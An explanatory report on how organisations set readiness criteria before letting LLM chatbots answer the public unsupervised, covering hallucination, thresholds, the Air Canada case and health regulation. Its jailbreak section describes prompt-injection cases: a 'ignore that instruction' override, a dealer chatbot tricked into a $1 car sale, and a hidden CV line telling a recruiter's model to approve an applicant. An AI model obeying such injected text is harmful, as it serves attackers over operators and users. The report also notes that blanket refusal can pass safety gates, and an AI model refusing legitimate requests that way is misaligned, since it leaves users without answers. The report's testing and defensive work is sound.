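# Readiness Criteria for Letting Generative Models Speak Directly to End Users

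## What changes when no one checks a model's words first

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. Many organisations use LLMs internally to help staff find documents or draft letters, and a growing number let them answer the public. In some of these public-facing services, an employee reads each reply before it goes out, or software picks a reply that staff wrote earlier. In others, the model produces direct output, which is text that reaches the user without a person approving it or a template fixing its wording. An organisation that allows direct output has to decide beforehand what evidence of good behaviour is enough, because nobody will catch individual mistakes before users see them. Readiness criteria are the standards it sets for that decision.

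### How a model produces a reply

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, based on the text so far. Software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (2026), a guide for life scientists, describes the two stages of training that produce these probabilities. Pre-training uses large collections of existing text, including any errors and outdated facts in them. Fine-tuning, usually with people's ratings of replies, then trains the model to follow instructions. It also produces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, so a customer who writes "I assume I can claim this after the flight?" may make a yes more likely. The model doesn't look up verified facts unless its operator adds a step that supplies them.

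The random draw is one reason why the same question can get different replies. Operators can remove it by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token, but replies still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining variation to server load. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch alters the order in which the chips add up numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order gives a very slightly different sum. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference is enough to change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply then follows from different text. Thinking Machines sent one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All the replies matched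 for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Rewritten code made all 1,000 replies identical but ran more slowly. A reply that never varies can still be wrong every time, and customers will phrase their questions differently anyway.

The differences among the Feynman replies were harmless, but replies can also differ in whether they are correct. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by asking 18 models elementary questions, grouped in families of four close variants, and repeating each question. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a family passed only if all sixteen replies were right, four to each variant, the average fell to 85.8%. The exam used questions that at least one model had already failed, and more than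 half involve images, so these figures do not predict the error rate of a text service. They do show that errors cluster on particular questions. If 3% of replies were wrong at random, only about 61% of families would pass, far below the actual share. A tester who asks each question once will therefore see some of the error-prone ones answered correctly by luck.

### Hallucination and retrieval

A hallucination is a statement that the model presents as fact but that is false or has no support in its sources. Maginative's *AI Hallucinations Are a Test-Taking Problem, Says OpenAI* reports that researchers asked for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, and got three different dates, all wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain why this happens in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. A model can learn patterns that recur throughout its training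 text, such as grammar, but a detail that appears only once gives it too little to learn from, so it makes errors on such details even if the text contains no mistakes. Later training could teach the model to decline, but the usual tests score only accuracy, so guessing scores higher on average than answering "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can abstain when uncertain.

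The wording of a model's answer gives customers little warning that it is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models with publicly downloadable weights 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with its key reference missing. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". When a question was incomplete, the models asked for clarification about a third of the time and otherwise mostly answered as if nothing were missing. The researchers had turned the models' reasoning off or down to its lowest setting, so other configurations may do better. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), but this difference is of very little use to a customer.

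A model is likely to get rare details wrong, such as an airline's refund rules, and the common remedy is retrieval. Software searches the organisation's documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, and the model composes its answer from them. Stanley and Lettie (2024), in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, a report from the American research organisation MITRE, describe two ways this fails. As the collection of documents grows, the search becomes less likely to find all the most relevant ones. The model may also misstate the passages it has, or add claims that conflict with them. Groundedness is the degree to which the supplied documents support the answer. An answer can be grounded but incorrect, as when the model faithfully summarises an out-of-date fares page.

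### One question, five arrangements

Suppose an airline gives bereaved passengers a reduced fare only if they apply before travelling. If a customer writes that their grandmother has died, that they fly tonight, and asks whether they can claim the reduced fare when they're back, the right answer is no.

The most restrictive arrangement is the conventional chatbot. Staff write and approve every template before launch, and software matches the customer's words to one of them. For example, "died" and "reduced fare" bring up the bereavement template, which explains who qualifies and, if staff included it, when to apply. This arrangement cannot catch a bad match, such as when the word "claim" brings up the lost-baggage form. If staff overlooked a mistake in a template, every customer who receives that template gets the mistake too.

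An LLM can take over the matching while the templates stay fixed. It copes better with varied phrasing, and could match "when I'm back" to the template on late claims. It may still select the wrong template, but the set of possible replies is finite, so testers can count how often the selection is right. Stanley and Lettie describe a looser variant in which the model translates approved text or changes its style. This gives up some of the protection, since a friendlier paraphrase can drop "not after travel". They also suggest using the model only at the design stage, to help staff draft templates, which leaves no model running in the live service.

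With human approval, the model writes freely and an employee reviews each draft before the customer sees it. If a draft wrongly says "Yes, send us the form within 90 days," an employee who checks the policy will change the answer to no. Review can catch errors that nobody foresaw, but it takes staff time for every message, and Stanley and Lettie warn that reviewers may become complacent or distracted. Some services instead send the reply immediately, mark it as unverified and have an expert check it later, but by then the customer may already have bought a ticket.

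The next step replaces the employee with guardrails. These are checks, separate from the model's main reply, that block or change a user's input or the model's output. A guardrail that compares the draft with the fares page could find the contradiction and block the "yes". A guardrail for abusive language would let the same draft through because it is polite. Guardrails catch errors that their designers anticipated and that software can detect, and they sometimes block good answers. Stanley and Lettie recommend combining several imperfect checks, in the hope that one will catch what another misses.

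When a model replies only in free text, no one but the customer is left to check the answer. If the model wrongly says "yes" in fluent English, the customer takes the flight. Operators often respond by adding a disclaimer. New York City did so after its MyCity chatbot gave answers that conflicted with the city's own policies, and officials then described the launch as a period of testing. According to Stanley and Lettie, controlled studies do not support the belief that disclaimers make people use chatbots more responsibly.

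Free text is direct output with or without guardrails. An organisation can use different arrangements for different topics. For example, an airline could answer refund questions from templates and let the model write freely about baggage sizes.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Unlike the grieving customer, some users will not ask honest questions. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce content that its rules forbid, such as help with malicious software. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's.

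Prompt injection is direct when the user types it. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of a service whose operator has instructed it to translate the user's text into French. The user types an order to ignore that instruction and output a taunt, and the service outputs the taunt. Stanley and Lettie list a real case from December 2023, in which a user got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree with any statement and then to "sell" a new car for $1.

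Prompt injection is indirect when the malicious instructions are in material that the model reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. Retrieval can create the same risk if outsiders can write in the documents that the software searches. The weakness comes from next-token prediction itself. The model receives the operator's instructions, the customer's message and the retrieved pages as one run of text, with no built-in boundary between instructions and information. David C therefore expects designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, but doubts that they will ever remove the flaw.

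An attacker can gain more from a successful injection when the model writes freely than when it only selects templates, because the model may make a promise that no one at the company ever considered. With templates, the attacker gets an approved reply to the wrong question.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known legal case about a chatbot's promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot replied that a customer who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced bereavement rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page that ruled out reductions once travel was complete.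 Moffatt bought tickets there and back, applied on 17 November and did not get the refund. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words".

The tribunal treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible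 for everything on it.

Air Canada also pointed to the correct page, but did not explain why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot or why customers should check one part of a website against another. As a third defence, it relied on the terms of its tariff but never filed a copy of them. Rivers ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

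The decision does not establish what kind of software the chatbot was. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about it, and Rivers described chatbots only in general terms, as automated systems that respond to a user's input. The conversation predated the release of ChatGPT, and a badly written template could have produced the same words. Stanley and Lettie nevertheless count the case among incidents in which a chatbot's ability to generate new content played a part, which is more than the tribunal's evidence supports. Liability did not depend on the type of software. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed automated tools. The ruling decided who was responsible for this chatbot's words, but it provides no evidence of how often language models make such errors.

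Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate, but did not say what reasonable care would have required.

### The five parts of a readiness criterion

A company can make "reasonable care" concrete by writing down, before testing, what the tests must show. A readiness criterion has five parts: a measure, a threshold, a test population, a level of confidence and a consequence of failing. The table shows these parts for the imaginary airline's criterion and for one that a real team used. The real team, King and colleagues (2026, *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit*), was deciding whether to add an LLM to a text-message service that helps people in Utah stop smoking.

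| Part | Imaginary airline | King and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of fare replies that contradict the airline's policy, in the view of at least two of three reviewers | Share of replies that at least two of three experts mark as problematic |
| Threshold | Below 2% | No more than 5% |
| Test population | A random sample of 500 fare questions from last year's customer messages | 100 relevant questions from a different LLM, then 50 off-topic ones |
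| Level of confidence | 95%: the upper confidence bound must also be below 2% | None |
| Consequence of failing | Fare questions stay on templates until a new version passes on fresh questions | Revise the model and start again, preferably with new questions |

The English version of the stop-smoking service passed, with three problematic replies in 100 and two in 50. The Spanish version failed because the experts accepted only 68 replies out of 100. The team traced much of the trouble to source documents it had only partly translated and to machine-translated test questions. The experts also disagreed about what counted as problematic in Spanish. None of this could be predicted from the English score, so a readiness criterion has to specify the population used for testing.

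The English version met the team's rule with three failures in 100, but that result doesn't show that its true failure rate was under 5%. The upper confidence bound, which is the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the results, is about 7.6% at 95% confidence. A 2% limit alone would allow ten failures in 500, but the airline's confidence requirement allows only four. King and colleagues call their own numbers pragmatic starting points, and they let any single expert escalate a reply that seemed dangerous, whatever the count.

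Readiness criteria, often missing a part or two, appear in three places. AI companies use them in pre-launch reviews. Regulated sectors such as health care and finance have rules that affect what a service must show before it deals with the public. Staged pilots, such as the British government's GOV.UK Chat and Utah's pilots of AI prescription renewal, set conditions for each expansion of use or reduction in human review.

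## Writing the criteria before the tests

An organisation fills in the five parts of a readiness criterion before anyone has seen a test result. It first describes the users, their topics and anything the model can do besides answer questions. It then lists the ways the service could fail, rates how serious each failure would be and estimates how many people would encounter it. Finally, it chooses a comparison, sets a threshold and names the people who may waive it.

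### Users, topics and failures

The same model can fail in different ways on different tasks. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of a medical chatbot. When it summarises a patient's history, it may leave out a condition or invent one. When it advises on how urgently someone needs care, it may suggest the wrong treatment, or recommend a lower level of care for certain groups. Similarly, an airline would have more possible failures to list if its chatbot could rebook flights, because a passenger could then lose their seat through a misunderstanding.

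Designers are poor at guessing what people will type. Guidance for chatbot builders from the University of Notre Dame recommends test questions in users' actual words, including vague and badly spelled ones. At least 15–20% should be edge cases, such as hostile messages, hints of a personal crisis and requests for someone else's records. Users also notice failures that an expert would not think to list and that a check for accuracy alone would miss. In January 2026 Alaska's courts released the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), a chatbot that helps people with probate, the legal process of settling a dead person's estate. According to Futurism's *Court System Says Hallucinating AI System Is Ready to Be Deployed*, test users were tired of hearing that everyone was sorry for their loss, so the team removed the chatbot's condolences.

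### Severity and exposure

Notre Dame rates answers as "correct", "thin", "wrong" or "harmful". Correct and thin answers are both acceptable, although a thin one is incomplete or awkward. Wrong answers are inaccurate, misleading or invented. An answer is harmful if it is wrong on something critical, fails to pass on a safety concern or reveals something private. IMDA judges severity by the subject, whether vulnerable people could suffer, whether the public uses the service and whether it connects to other systems. Open-ended questions and a lack of human oversight make failures more likely, and a public chatbot with direct output usually has both.

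Even a very low failure rate can produce many errors. If one in every 10,000 conversations contains a serious error, a million conversations a month will contain about 100. A customer who has ten conversations in a year has about a one in 1,000 chance of encountering a serious error that year.

The same arithmetic, run backwards, produces a threshold:

highest tolerable failure rate = tolerable harms ÷ (conversations where the failure could occur × share of failures that cause harm)

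Suppose 20,000 of the imaginary airline's million monthly conversations are about fares, and a quarter of the customers who get a wrong fare answer lose money by acting on it. At the 2% limit in the airline's original criterion, 400 customers a month would get a wrong answer and 100 would lose money. If each lost what Jake Moffatt won in damages, together they would lose about 65,000 Canadian dollars a month. If the airline will accept only five customers a month losing money this way, the limit becomes 5 ÷ (20,000 × 0.25), or 0.1%.

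Five is an average here. If errors occur independently, the number would exceed five in about 38% of months by chance alone. To stay at five or fewer in 95% of months, the airline would need a failure rate of about 0.05%, so it has to specify in the criterion whether five is an average or a limit to be met in 95% of months. The share of failures that cause harm is also a guess until the airline has complaints to study, and if half of the misled customers lose money, the tolerable rate halves.

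Repeating the calculation for other failures gives very different limits.

| Failure | Conversations a month | Share causing harm | Tolerable harm | Highest tolerable failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fare answer is incomplete, so the customer has to ask again | 20,000 | All | 2,000 a month | 10% |
| Fare answer contradicts the airline's policy | 20,000 | 1 in 4 | 5 a month | 0.1% |
| Wrong answer about carrying medical oxygen | 500 | 1 in 5 | 1 in ten years | 1 in 12,000 |

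The airline would need two years of real conversations to collect 12,000 questions about oxygen, so it would do better to answer such questions from a template.

One average score cannot replace these separate limits. Questions about oxygen make up one conversation in 2,000, so a model that got them all wrong would lose only 0.05 percentage points of overall accuracy. IMDA similarly warns that an app could pass with 99% accuracy while the other 1% of its answers are dangerous. Even if the airline gave severe failures more weight in the average, enough good answers about baggage could still offset a dangerous one about oxygen.

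### Four kinds of threshold

An absolute rate is a fixed ceiling, such as 0.1%. Anyone can compare a result with it without measuring anything else, and it can be calculated directly from the exposure arithmetic. Commercial checklists often skip that calculation. The *LLM Testing Checklist* from QAwerk, a software-testing company, allows a hallucination rate of around 5% for a customer-facing chatbot and less than 1% for a medical or legal assistant, but gives no calculation for either figure. HumanSignal, which sells tools for evaluating AI, recommends a failure rate below 2% on priority requests. Richpanel, which sells AI for customer service, sets its bar at 95–99% accuracy on a client's past enquiries, although a service at the bottom of that range makes five times as many errors as one at the top. At a million conversations a month, a 1% hallucination rate would affect 10,000 conversations,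 and whether that is tolerable depends on what the hallucinations are about. Older industry advice was vaguer. *A State-of-the-practice Release-readiness Checklist for Generative AI-based Software Products* (Patel, Boucher and colleagues, 2024) drew on 65 industry sources, and its entry on evaluation before launch lists methods such as human review and red teaming but no pass mark.

An absolute rate also means little without knowing which prompts were tested. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default threshold of 95% safe responses to prompts designed to provoke unsafe or embarrassing answers. If one real conversation in 1,000 contained such a prompt, a chatbot that just passed would respond unsafely to about 50 of them in a million conversations. If 5% of its replies to ordinary questions were unsafe, there would be about 50,000 unsafe replies.

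The second kind of threshold is "no worse than a human". IMDA considers this a reasonable minimum when an app takes over work that people used to do. It prevents an organisation from demanding more of a model than its own staff achieve. Slashdot's *What Happened When Alaska's Court System Tried Answering Questions* quotes Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, telling NBC News that AVA had to be "100% accurate", which few human help desks could manage. To use this threshold fairly, the organisation has to put the same questions to its staff and have the same reviewers grade both sets of answers. Equal error rates can still have unequal effects, because clerks will probably each make different mistakes, while a model may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks.

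"No worse than the service replaced" is a broader comparison, because it includes the people the old service left without an answer. Suppose the airline's phone line gets 20,000 calls about fares a month. Staff answer 17,000 of them, 2% wrongly, and 3,000 callers give up. A model that answered all 20,000 questions with the same 2% error rate would mislead 400 customers instead of 340, but 3,000 more people would get an answer. The switch is worthwhile if leaving a customer without an answer is more than one-fiftieth as bad as misleading one. The airline's 0.1% limit would block this model, and 3,000 callers a month would still go unanswered. The airline may still prefer the stricter limit, but it should take those callers into account when it chooses.

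This comparison has weaknesses too. A bad old service sets a low bar, and one that used only templates provides no baseline for invented promises. IMDA also recommends that each new version be at least as safe as the last. If "at least as safe" in practice allows a loss of half a percentage point per update, safety can fall by two and a half points over five updates. The airline should therefore also compare each update with the version it first approved.

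Some failures are so serious that an organisation will accept none in testing, however good the other results are. IMDA calls this zero-failure threshold a "hard gate" and applies it to illegal material, such as content that sexually exploits children, and to high-stakes topics such as self-harm. At Notre Dame, a single harmful rating blocks a launch. IMDA acknowledges that a model with no failures in testing may still fail in use. A hard gate is also easier to pass when the test has fewer questions. A model that fails one dangerous question in 100 has an 82% chance of passing a test of 20 questions, but only a 5% chance of passing one of 300. A criterion with a hard gate therefore has to set the number of questions too.

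A model can also pass a hard gate by refusing everything near the topic. IMDA warns that an app may look safe because it refuses most requests, and recommends also testing it on legitimate ones. The airline could pair its gate on oxygen with a limit on over-refusal, so that a customer who asks where to find the oxygen form still gets an answer. The airline can set different types of thresholds for different failures, except where a law or regulator has already set the standard.

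### Why the threshold comes first

Notre Dame tells its staff to write down what counts as good enough before they know the results, because a bar set afterwards "drifts to match whatever you got". By the time results arrive, the team has spent months on the service and may have promised a launch date. It can also see which failures would block the launch, and it can usually find an excuse for each one, such as an odd question, a harsh reviewer or a problem that someone has already fixed.

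Discussion can easily reduce the number of failures a team counts, as it did for the stop-smoking service in Utah. In the English tests, reviewers marked five replies as problematic. Three mentioned an app outside the recommended services, and two were too long and were slow to steer the user back to the topic. After discussion, the experts decided that all five were acceptable. This did not affect the result, because the original count already met the threshold the team had fixed in advance. If the team had been free to set the threshold afterwards, a similar discussion could have turned a failing score into a passing one.

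Marz said the AVA team in Alaska had wanted to match what the court's human facilitators could share, but "did shift our goals on this project a little bit". The notes to the *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast Episode*, from a podcast for court managers, describe how the team tested AVA with 91 questions, refined its answers over several rounds and then kept 15 questions for continued checks. They mention no pass mark. Narrowing an ambitious service can be sensible, but without a written threshold an outsider cannot tell whether the team did that or lowered its standards. The caution also delayed the project, which was planned for three months and took more than a year and three months.

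IMDA lets organisations adjust a threshold after testing. They may tighten it if the failures are worse than expected, or relax it if another safeguard reduces the harm, provided they have evidence and document the change. Relaxing a threshold is safer if the organisation treats it as a waiver, with a written reason and a named person responsible. QAwerk wants the product, engineering and quality-assurance teams to agree the thresholds at the start. All three work on the product, so the airline should also include someone who will deal with the consequences, such as the head of customer complaints.

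### An acceptance framework for public health chatbots

The Utah team, King and colleagues, developed *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* because ordinary testing had not settled whether to launch their model. It had impressed the team and been through red teaming, but the project's leaders still hesitated and wanted a concrete benchmark. The researchers examined three existing frameworks for health AI, which listed qualities to consider, such as safety and reliability, but set no pass marks.

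In their procedure, a language model generates 25 topics and four questions on each, and experts replace any that seem unrealistic. This model comes from a different company than the chatbot's model, because models tend to favour their own output. The team shuffles the 100 questions and enters no more than ten in a row, so that earlier replies can influence later ones as they might in real use. At least three experts then review every reply independently, including at least one who had no part in building the chatbot.

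In every project, a reply is problematic if it contains harmful fabrications or stigmatising language, encourages physical harm, or falls outside the chatbot's remit. For the stop-smoking service, the team also counted replies as problematic if they gave specific medical advice, named a medication, or gave advice on quitting without referring the user to approved services. Reviewers received examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies for each problem.

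The framework limits replies that two reviewers mark as problematic to 5%, and it requires the reviewers to score at least 0.80 on AC1. This measure of agreement allows for chance and equals 1 when the reviewers agree on everything. On relevant questions, the English reviewers scored 0.85, but the Spanish reviewers scored only 0.45. A chatbot that passes is then tested on 50 off-topic questions under similar rules. If a single reviewer sees a serious danger, the reply goes to the developers and project leaders. If they disagree about it, several groups have to deliberate, so that no one party can dismiss the concern.

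The agreement rule can pass a chatbot even when reviewers flag many of its replies. Suppose three reviewers each flag five of the 100 replies, and no two flag the same one. Experts have then flagged 15 replies, but the official count is zero and AC1 is about 0.89, so the chatbot passes unless a reviewer invokes the safety override. Unhelpful replies can also pass. Under the stop-smoking project's definition, a chatbot that answered every question with the state quitline's number would probably pass.

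Repeated attempts also let a chatbot pass by luck, even if new questions each time stop the team from tuning it to the old ones. With a true failure rate of 7%, the chatbot has about a 29% chance of passing any one round of 100 questions. If revisions between rounds left that rate unchanged, it would have about a 75% chance of passing at least once in four rounds. A stricter version would limit the number of attempts or require a better score after each failure.

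King and colleagues present their framework as a final check on ordinary use. They expect teams to have already done red teaming and user testing, and they leave research ethics review and any regulatory assessment to the bodies responsible. Passing is necessary for launch but not sufficient. They say clinical uses, such as advice on prescriptions, may need stricter limits and additional review by clinicians.

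### Singapore's Starter Kit

IMDA covers a wider range of risks and lets the organisation set more of the numbers. Its guidance is based partly on a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) concluded that risk depends heavily on context, and that a clinical application can tolerate less error than a customer service chatbot. IMDA therefore rejects a universal pass mark, but it sets out tests for five common risks.

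| Risk | What the tests look for |
|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Correct answers within the app's subject, and refusals outside it |
| Bias in decisions | Different error rates between groups, or a decision that changes when only a detail such as gender changes |
| Undesirable content | Which kinds of harmful content appear, how easily, and whether the app also refuses safe requests |
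| Data leakage | Which private data the app reveals, how easily, and whether it withholds information it should give |
| Adversarial prompts | Resistance to direct and indirect prompt injection |

IMDA recommends testing the complete app first, because that is what users will use. If it fails, testers then examine its parts, such as the document search or the guardrails, to find out why. Examining the parts can be worthwhile even if the app passes, because it may give a correct answer after retrieving the wrong document.

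The pilot also showed why an organisation needs separate criteria for each language. The guardrails on a manufacturer's internal chatbot could pass in English but fail in Chinese, much as the stop-smoking service passed in English and failed in Spanish. Another test, of a public health chatbot, used about 500 standard cases and 700 adversarial prompts, and scored replies on a five-point scale from full refusal to full compliance with an inappropriate request. The testers found that synthetic prompts alone were not enough and that domain experts had to help define the thresholds.

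In the Starter Kit, IMDA suggests at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one, as good practice and not as a statistical guarantee. For rare failures, it says that detecting a rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts. That figure is far too low, because 10,000 prompts would reveal at least one such failure only about 63% of the time, and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000.

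## What the law requires in health care, finance and other regulated services

A company whose chatbot gives medical, psychological or investment advice has to start with the law, which may ban the service, require prior approval or require testing. As of December 2026, the main American, British and European rules set no maximum error rate for a chatbot that generates free-form text. A regulated company therefore usually has to choose its own limit, as an airline can for wrong fare answers, and be ready to defend it to a regulator or a court.

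### When a chatbot is a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease, whether or not it contains a language model. A chatbot that suggests bedtime routines is a wellness product, but it becomes a device if its maker sells it as a treatment for insomnia. Congress has exempted software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, and some software that advises health professionals. The second exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients. The FDA revised its guidance on both exemptions in January 2026 but didn't add a passing score for chatbots.

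The intended-use test is hard to apply to a product that can be used to discuss anything. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records an objection from Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research charity, that the categories of wellness tool and mental health device overlap and that a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. The FDA also has a middle category of low-risk devices, for which it chooses not to enforce its requirements.

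If a device needs FDA review, its maker must submit evidence before launch. A device that resembles one already on the market can use the 510(k) route if its maker shows that the two are substantially equivalent. New kinds of device go through De Novo review, and the riskiest need full premarket approval. None of these routes guarantees evidence that patients do better. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports that only 34 of 1,357 authorised AI devices were linked to registered prospective trials. Researchers had evaluated just three on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital.

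The FDA has cleared at least one device in which an LLM talks to patients. UpDoc, an app for people with type 2 diabetes who take insulin, received 510(k) clearance on 23 December 2025, which its maker announced the following June. Patients report their blood sugar by voice or text and receive instructions under their doctor's plan. According to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. The clearance is therefore a precedent for separating the conversation from the medical decision, but it does not show that the FDA would accept a model's own judgement about insulin.

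Some companies can launch without this review. In a pilot called TEMPO, the FDA doesn't enforce premarket authorisation for selected devices that treat chronic conditions within a particular Medicare programme, while the manufacturers collect and report data from real use. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether these devices work for the uses in the pilot, so a buyer should not treat selection as evidence that they do. By 21 August 2026 the FDA had chosen four companies. One is Limbic, whose AI voice agent gives cognitive behavioural therapy to Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety (Becker's Behavioral Health, *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*).

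### What the FDA's advisers heard

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, held its first meeting in November 2024, on generative AI in medical devices. In its briefing paper for the panel, the FDA warned that existing quantitative tests might not be enough to ensure safe use, according to a summary by the Norwegian Directorate of Health. The agency suggested adding qualitative evaluation and asked makers to consider whether generative AI would put a device in a higher risk class than a non-generative alternative.

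The second meeting, in November 2025, covered generative devices for mental health. Michelle Tarver, director of the FDA's device centre, said the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices but no generative one for a mental health condition. Digital therapies without AI already need well-controlled clinical trials, and FDA staff discussed how to design such trials for generative products, including the choice of control group and how long to follow patients. Committee members saw promise in the technology. ICT&health's *FDA assesses AI-driven digital mental health devices* (2025) reports that they also stressed how susceptible people are to AI output, how hard it is to monitor risks such as suicidal thoughts, and the possible effects of long-term use.

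Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth College told the meeting that his team's first models, trained on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts, gave unsafe or ineffective replies. The team then wrote its own training examples, based on cognitive behavioural therapy, and the resulting chatbot, Therabot, produced strong improvements in symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders in a randomised trial. This result supports Therabot under the conditions of that trial, but it is little evidence about other therapy chatbots, since the same team's earlier models had failed.

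Witnesses disagreed about how much regulators should require of these products. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, argued that existing rules deal with the main risks of low-risk products. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen wanted rigorous trials for any AI therapy tool. A committee member, Dr Liran, asked how to stop companies from satisfying a "human in the loop" rule with too few humans. Chase Chick, who runs a company that uses licensed counsellors in that role, replied that regulations must require enough professionals for the number of users.

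### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, its most detailed ideas on the subject so far, and asked for comments by 19 October. The agency says on its page for the paper that the document is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence it will expect in applications. The paper therefore contains no requirements for companies to meet, but they can use it to see which questions a reviewer may ask.

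The FDA's discussion paper rates each function of a device on two scales: how far it directs or takes action, and how bad the consequences of a wrong output could be. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares device applications, gives the FDA's examples in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high-risk, even though the chatbot only supplies information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower the rating. Advice to patients may rate higher than the same advice to clinicians, because patients are less able to notice a mistake.

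The FDA describes ten kinds of laboratory test for the finished product, including tests of emergency recognition, dosing arithmetic, prompt injection and consistency over repeated runs. The maker would set its methods and acceptance criteria before testing. Graders, including any language model used to grade answers, would have to be independent of both the maker and the model's developer. Refusing too often and sending everyone to the emergency department both count as failures.

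Some form of clinical confirmation would follow these tests, depending on the risk. The least demanding option is to run the device on past patients' data. In a "shadow" deployment, the device processes live cases, but the people giving care do not see its outputs. More demanding options use actors as patients, have clinicians judge real cases, or follow patients in a prospective study.

For questions with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with either the consensus of a qualified panel or a median clinician. The choice matters because the panel can be a much stricter standard. If a panel agrees on the best advice in 100 cases and the median clinician matches it in 85, a device that matches it in 86 does better than the median clinician but still departs from the panel's advice in 14 cases.

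The law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA's discussion paper does not specify how much testing each level of risk would require, how the levels relate to the agency's existing device classes, or which chatbots are devices. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which would gain from lighter applications, supports the exchange. It argues that a study before launch measures one version of a model on one population, and that monitoring catches unpredictable failures. Abrams, by contrast, had argued at the 2025 meeting that the FDA too often approves first and evaluates problems later, and that a company could use the authorisation to defend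 itself when harmed patients seek redress. Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could monitor products that keep changing. Their objection is strongest where a single failure could be fatal, since monitoring detects a failure only after it has reached a patient. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, health care providers and companies submitted hundreds of comments.

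### Therapy and companion chatbots

American states have acted without waiting for the FDA. In August 2025 Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, under which only a licensed professional may provide therapy to the public. The professional may use AI for administrative work and some other support, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients or make therapeutic decisions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The ban applies even if a company shows that its chatbot is safe.

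Utah's HB 452, from 2025, covers generative chatbots whose conversations resemble confidential ones with a therapist, if the supplier presents the chatbot as able to provide therapy or a reasonable person would believe that it can. This test is broader than the FDA's, which depends on the maker's intention. Suppliers must tell users that they are talking to AI. Mondaq's *Utah Enacts AI Amendments Targeted at Mental Health Chatbots and Generative AI* puts the maximum fine at $2,500 per violation.

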